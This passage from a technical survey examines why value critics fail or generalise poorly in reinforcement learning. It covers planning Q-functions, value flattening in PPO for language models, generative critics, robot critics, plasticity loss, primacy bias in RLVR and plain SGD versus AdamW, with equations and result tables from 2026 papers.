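The source of the games changed along with the number of positions per game, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlated positions. But it shows that a value network can overfit badly without bootstrapping. Any critic that learns from complete episodes can overfit in the same way, because each episode contains many similar states and only one outcome.

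### Accurate values for only one action

*Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (Müller, Oster and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in automated planning that did not involve noise or correlated outcomes. The problems include stacking blocks and delivering parcels, and the effect of every action is known. A conventional planner found optimal plans for small problems, and graph neural networks learned Q-functions from those plans by ordinary regression. The Q-function predicts the lowest cost of any plan that starts with a given action, so the best action has the lowest value.

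The networks predicted the costs of the planner's chosen actions fairly accurately, but often predicted almost the same costs for the other actions. The table shows averages over ten kinds of problem for three ways of turning a planning state into a graph. The penalty in the last two columns applies whenever another action's predicted cost is less than 1 plus the true cost of the planner's choice.

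| Network | Error on planner's action | Gap to other actions | Error with penalty | Gap with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 4.69 |
| Graph of objects | 1.37 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 7.66 |
| Graph of objects and facts | 2.15 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 6.66 |

Each training state had a target for only one action. If the optimal plan from a state has a cost of 5, a network that predicts 5 for every action there has zero loss, but its policy effectively picks at random. The missing targets resemble the missing pair in the bus-engine example, except that without bootstrapping, the values of the planner's actions stay accurate and only the ranking of actions is affected.

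Müller and colleagues then gave the policies larger and larger problems until they solved fewer than 30% of them. On the block-stacking problems, the relational network's policy reached size 5 without the penalty and size 54 with it. Without the penalty, the network lacked the information that the planner's action is the best one, which explains part of the original failure. (This information is slightly wrong when two actions are equally good, but the policy still picks one of them.) A network trained to predict state values from the same plans reached size 52 without any penalty, so the plans held enough information for a much better policy. However, that policy has the advantage of looking up the state each action leads to.

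### Flat predictions in language-model training

When a language model learns by reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). For mathematics problems, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. PPO trains a critic alongside the model to predict the reward from each partial response. The earlier comparison in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* favoured the final reward as the critic's target over slightly bootstrapped targets. With $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, this target is the same for every token in a response.

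Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, checked how accurate such critics are. They took 64 responses, stopped each at 19 points, and had the same model finish it 128 to 256 times from each point. The share of correct answers estimates the true value of the partial response. This value often rose or fell sharply when the model found a key step or made a mistake. The critic's predictions hardly moved, and sometimes moved in the wrong direction, which they call value flattening. During training, the critic became better at distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

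One of their two explanations comes from splitting the loss. Let $v_t$ be the prediction at token $t$, $\bar v$ the average prediction over all the tokens of a response, and $R$ the final reward. Each error is the sum of two parts:

$$v_t - R = (v_t - \bar v) + (\bar v - R)$$

Squaring this and averaging over the tokens also produces the cross term $2(\bar v - R)(v_t - \bar v)$, which averages to zero because the deviations from a mean cancel out. That leaves

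$$\operatorname{mean}_t\big[(R - v_t)^2\big] = (R - \bar v)^2 + \operatorname{Var}_t(v_t)$$

The first term fits the average prediction to the outcome. The second term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalises all variation, including correct variation.

For example, a three-token response might have a 0.5 chance of success at the first token. The second token is equally likely to raise the chance to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2, and it stays there at the third. If the chance rises and the response is correct, the true values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8 have squared errors of 0.25, 0.04 and 0.04, which average 0.11. The mean prediction is 0.7, so the fit contributes 0.09 of this average and the variation contributes 0.02. A critic that predicted 0.7 throughout would have a loss of only 0.09 on this response.

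### Why the penalty is not a sufficient explanation

The penalty doesn't make flat predictions the best solution overall. At the first token, the critic can't know which path the response will take, so it has to give the same prediction for both. Averaged over all possible responses in the example, the losses are as follows:

| Critic | Fit of the mean | Penalty on variation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
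| True values | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A critic has a lower expected squared error when it predicts the true values than when it predicts flattened ones. The final reward is a noisy target, but its expected value at each state is the true value, and expected squared error is lowest there. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising this loss would therefore lead to the correct values. Flattening needs a further cause, such as limited data or the way the network learns.

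Limited data matter because long responses almost never repeat. Beyond the first few tokens, each partial response appears only once, with one outcome, and a single example cannot show how much of that outcome was due to the current step and how much to luck in later ones. A critic could fit the training data by recognising a response and predicting its final outcome at every step, as AlphaGo's network did. PPO keeps generating new responses, so the critic has few chances to memorise any one of them, but the same mathematics problems may recur.

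The way the network learns is Li and colleagues' other explanation. Adjacent states share all but one token, and the critic's internal features for them are very similar. If $h_t$ is the last layer's feature vector at token $t$, the gradient for the output weights is

$$g_t = 2\,(v_t - R)\,h_t$$

Similar features and errors of the same sign therefore give similar gradients, and hundreds of tokens push the predictions in the same direction. Training then corrects the shared level long before the differences between states, as in the earlier two-state example with fixed targets. In their measurements, gradients from the same response grew less similar as the tokens got further apart, which supports this account.

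Bootstrapping shifts this balance towards the differences, and bootstrapped critics on Atari learned to update states more independently of one another. Critics trained on final outcomes may therefore smooth their value estimates too much where bootstrapped critics smooth them too little, but no experiment has compared the two on the same language-model responses.

### Larger mazes and fewer targets

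To see whether flattening also occurs outside language models, Li and colleagues trained critics on Frozen Lake, the grid game that Veselý and colleagues had used. The true value of a square is the probability of reaching the goal from it without falling into a hole, so they could compare the critics' predictions with the true values across the whole map. As they enlarged the map, the predictions became smoother and less accurate. But they kept the training settings the same, so the critics also had less experience of each square on larger maps, and the result doesn't show which of the proposed causes was responsible.

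The remedy is to apply the value loss at only a few points in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with one more near the end of very long responses. After subtracting each response's average, the squared error of the values fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at these three points. These are the same points at which the new critic had received its targets, so the figures don't show how much it improved elsewhere. The resulting language models also did better on mathematics tests:

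| Training method | Accuracy, 4 billion parameters | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, targets at every token | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| GRPO, no critic | 39.3% | 47.9% |
| PPO, targets at a few tokens | 45.6% | 50.5% |

It is hard to say why the remedy works. The loss splits in the same way for three points as for three thousand, so the critic is still fully penalised for variation between the points it uses. Similar gradients are a better explanation, but three randomly placed points gave an accuracy of 36.6% with the smaller model, no better than using every token. The closest two of three random points are on average an eighth of the response apart, or 500 tokens in a response of 4,000, which should avoid most of the near-duplicate gradients. Using 16 or 64 points also removed most of the gain. The location of the points therefore matters for reasons that neither explanation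 fully covers. Covering the end of the response may be one reason, because leaving out the extra late point lowered accuracy to 44.1% and raised the rate of repetitive output from 1% to 18%.

A flat critic also does less damage here than a wrong Q-function does in Q-learning. PPO multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the outcome minus the critic's prediction, here $R - v_t$. Subtracting a prediction that depends only on the state doesn't change the average policy gradient, because the token probabilities always sum to 1 and so the subtracted term averages to zero. A poor prediction mainly adds noise to each batch's gradient. It can still skew PPO's updates, because PPO takes several steps on the same batch and clips large changes in probability.

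### Critics that reason before they predict

Perhaps an ordinary critic can't compute the right values. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) isolated value learning by keeping the policy fixed and training critics on the final rewards of its responses. This removed bootstrapping and kept the training targets from changing. They tuned critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and trained each size ten times. On held-out problems, the larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied sharply between runs of the same size.

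The proposed explanation is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps in one pass, whereas some value functions may require many more. A bigger network of the same kind would still have this limit, but writing out intermediate reasoning would remove it. Shan and colleagues therefore built a generative critic, a language model that assesses the partial solution in words and then gives a score from 0 to 10. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of $1 - (R - \hat v)^2$ for a prediction $\hat v$. Its errors were lower at every model size and fell as the model grew. The table compares mean squared errors on the training distribution and on three other sets of problems.

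| Problems | Ordinary critic | Generative critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training problems | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| Easier mathematics | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| Harder mathematics | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| General science | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

This is some of the best evidence on how language-model critics generalise, because it directly measures value error on unfamiliar problems. The ordinary critic also ranked possible next steps poorly, picking the best of eight in 20% of cases, compared with 33% for the generative critic and 12.5% for chance.

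The theory is less firmly established than the improvement. It shows, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that a transformer can't compute the value functions of some problems in one pass, but it doesn't show that school and competition mathematics is among those problems. The generative critic also had other advantages. Its prompt gave the model's size and average success rate, and removing these hints raised the error from 0.051 to 0.058. It also scored whole segments of a response instead of single tokens, which spaces out the targets much as the sparse remedy does. Since the sparse remedy reduced errors without changing the network, limited computation can't be the only problem with ordinary critics.

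Better value estimates improved the final policy only modestly. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 51.9% with the generative critic, 50.4% with an ordinary critic and 50.2% with GRPO. Each training iteration with the generative critic used about 2.1 times as much compute as one with standard PPO.

### Robot critics that see too little

Critics can also make a robot's policy less general. In *WCM*, Fei, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a variant of PPO to train a large model in simulation to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They tested it on unfamiliar objects, scenes and starting positions, where its success rose at first and then dropped late in training. When they replaced all of the critic's predictions with zero, the model did better on unfamiliar tasks than one trained with the critic to a similar success rate on the training tasks.

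They say only that overfitting may be linked to the critic. Setting all of the critic's predictions to zero also makes the policy's updates noisier, and that noise could improve generalisation by itself. The PPO variant mixes real rewards with critic predictions when it estimates how good an action was, so this test doesn't rule out bootstrapping as a cause.

Fei and colleagues tested two critics without bootstrapping on a real robot arm, training both to predict complete returns. Training with a critic that received one image at a time led the robot to push its gripper into the table while folding cloth. Fei and colleagues explain that a gripper at table height usually meant a successful grasp, and a single image doesn't show whether the arm is moving freely or pressing against the surface. Their own critic receives several past images and is also trained to predict its internal representation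 of the next one. It raised success at cloth folding from 29 to 38 out of 50 attempts with one of the two robot models.

In simulation, extra images helped reliably only after this prediction task was added. With it, one robot model's success rate rose from 90.9% to 91.9% on the training tasks and from 49.3% to 64.4% on unfamiliar ones, so the new critic mainly improved generalisation. Another model's success rates rose by only 1.3 and 0.8 percentage points, respectively. The results suggest that regression on returns does too little to teach a critic how its surroundings change, even when the images contain that information.

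### Plasticity loss in the policy itself

PPO can also lose plasticity through its actor, however good its critic is. For robot control, the actor usually outputs a mean movement $\mu(s)$ and adds random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$. As the agent grows more confident, $\sigma$ tends to shrink. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what this does to training. The gradient of an action's log-probability with respect to the weights behind the mean is

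$$\nabla \log \pi(a|s) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,J(s)^\top \xi, \qquad \xi = \frac{a - \mu(s)}{\sigma}$$

where $J(s)$ lists how the mean responds to each weight. The typical size of $\xi$ is about 1 whatever $\sigma$ is, so the gradient grows in proportion to $1/\sigma$. The curvature of the loss grows in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the gradients become ten times as large and the curvature a hundred times as large, and plain gradient descent needs a learning rate about a hundred times smaller to stay stable. The curvature also becomes concentrated in a few directions.

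Researchers associate all these changes with plasticity loss, and Grieco and colleagues report that $\sigma$ significantly affected how much plasticity PPO lost in their experiments. They also argue that some known remedies work by indirectly affecting $\sigma$. The theorems assume, among other conditions, that the gradient of the mean does not vanish as $\sigma$ shrinks, and they concern the symptoms of plasticity loss, not the ability to learn itself.

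This mechanism doesn't apply to language models, which choose from a list of tokens and have no $\sigma$. When a language model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to its own score is $1 - 0.99 = 0.01$. Confidence therefore usually makes the gradients smaller, which can also slow learning.

### The pull of pre-training

Many language models now learn without a critic, so they have no value network that could overfit. GRPO, a widely used method, instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares the rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Every token in a correct answer then gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.43 \approx 1.7$, and every token in a wrong one gets about −0.6.

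Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, argue that a form of primacy bias remains in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answers. They use the term for the influence of pre-training, not of an agent's first experiences of reinforcement learning. They claim that the model keeps relying on features it already has, improves on problems it can already solve, and learns little from hard ones.

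The first test used a small network that classified handwritten digits. The network saw some digits much more often than others in pre-training, and was then trained with GRPO, which rewarded correct answers. The more uneven the pre-training, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits. GRPO also reduced the share of images that the pre-trained network could classify correctly at least once in several attempts, but not for a network that started from random weights. Because the experimenters controlled the pre-training data, this is good evidence that earlier training can hold back later learning.

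Each trained language model was compared with a linear approximation around its starting weights. If the approximation is accurate, the model has adjusted its outputs without changing its features much. The two diverged by 0.04 to 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained on worked examples. Reinforcement learning therefore changed these four models little, but they may still have been able to change more, since any smooth network is almost linear for small enough changes to its weights.

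Nguyen and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on easy problems, hard problems or both. The table shows how many test problems each version solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training | Olympiad problems | Minerva problems | MATH-500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All problems | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
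| Hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

This measure gives a lot of weight to rare successes. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Training on easy problems reduced such rare successes, while training on hard ones roughly preserved them. With four times as much training on hard problems, the overall share fell because the model forgot easy problems, but it kept solving more of the problems that the starting model never had.

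GRPO itself can explain part of the slow progress on hard problems. If a model has a 1% chance of success, eight attempts all fail 92% of the time. All the rewards are then equal and every advantage is zero, so even a perfectly flexible model would learn nothing from that question. Nikishin and colleagues' test, which gives the same experience to a fresh network, isn't practical here because a language model with random weights would almost never solve a problem. So the digit experiment supports primacy bias much better than the language-model results do.

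### Plain SGD without the usual disadvantage

Supervised training of large language models usually goes badly with plain SGD, but reinforcement learning seems to be different. *Do We Need Adam?* compared SGD with AdamW on three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO and mathematics problems. Average scores on held-out tests, with responses of up to about 3,000 tokens, were close:

| Model | AdamW | Plain SGD |
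|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 55.6% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 46.0% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29.2% | 29.4% |

With longer responses, AdamW was 1.4 points ahead on the smaller Qwen model and SGD was slightly ahead on the others. SGD needed a much higher learning rate than AdamW.

The measurements suggest why Adam's two running averages help less in reinforcement learning. In supervised training, the average of past gradients pointed in almost the same direction as the current gradient, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. In reinforcement learning the similarity was about zero, so the average did not help predict the current gradient's direction. The average of squared gradients also varied much less between weights, which leaves less for Adam to correct.

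SGD changed only about 0.01% to 0.06% of the policy's weights in the Qwen experiments on mathematics, compared with about 9% for AdamW. Many of its steps were so small that they disappeared when the computer rounded the weights. With so few weights changed, the result is weak evidence about whether SGD itself tends to find generalising solutions. Nearly all of the finished model's abilities come from earlier training, and SGD only had to preserve them. Nguyen and colleagues regard such sparse changes as a sign of rigidity, but the test scores don't suggest that changing fewer weights did harm.

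A smaller test used PPO and trained both the policy and the critic with plain SGD. The policies again scored about as well on average as with AdamW, although on one competition test the smaller model scored 37.4% with SGD and 43.4% with AdamW. In the 8-billion-parameter model, SGD changed 8% of the critic's weights and AdamW changed 61%. The test scored the models' answers but didn't measure the critics' value errors. Similar scores don't show that the two critics were equally accurate, because a poor critic mainly adds noise to PPO's updates.

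### Which failures carry over

How far a failure carries over depends mainly on whether it needs the network's own predictions in its targets.

| Failure | Critics trained on final outcomes | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that inflate their own targets | Can't occur | Can't occur with final rewards as targets, but possible with bootstrapped ones |
| Errors that add up from step to step | Don't occur, but the outcomes are noisier | The same |
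| Wrong values for actions missing from the data | Occurs in planning | Less of a risk when the model trains on its own responses |
| Memorised outcomes | Occurred in Go | Possible, but not separated from other causes of flat predictions |
| Reduced ability to learn | Possible, since the data can still change | Slow learning on hard problems, with the cause unsettled |

TD-overfitting is not in the table because its definition requires bootstrapped targets. AlphaGo's network had ordinary overfitting, and training on a larger number of independent games nearly eliminated it. More data of the same kind would not have fixed the planning networks, because it would still have lacked targets for the other actions.

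The language-model experiments are small by current standards. The policies had at most 8 billion parameters and the largest critic had 14 billion, and most of the tasks were mathematics problems with one checkable answer. Shan and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary critics would still be inaccurate if they were larger, but the gain from sparse targets was much smaller in the larger of the two models that Li and colleagues trained. It is unknown whether value flattening persists in the largest models, or in agents that work for hours and receive a reward only at the end. Long tasks make it harder to choose targets, because a single final outcome gives little information about each of thousands of decisions, while bootstrapping brings back errors that accumulate from one decision to the next.
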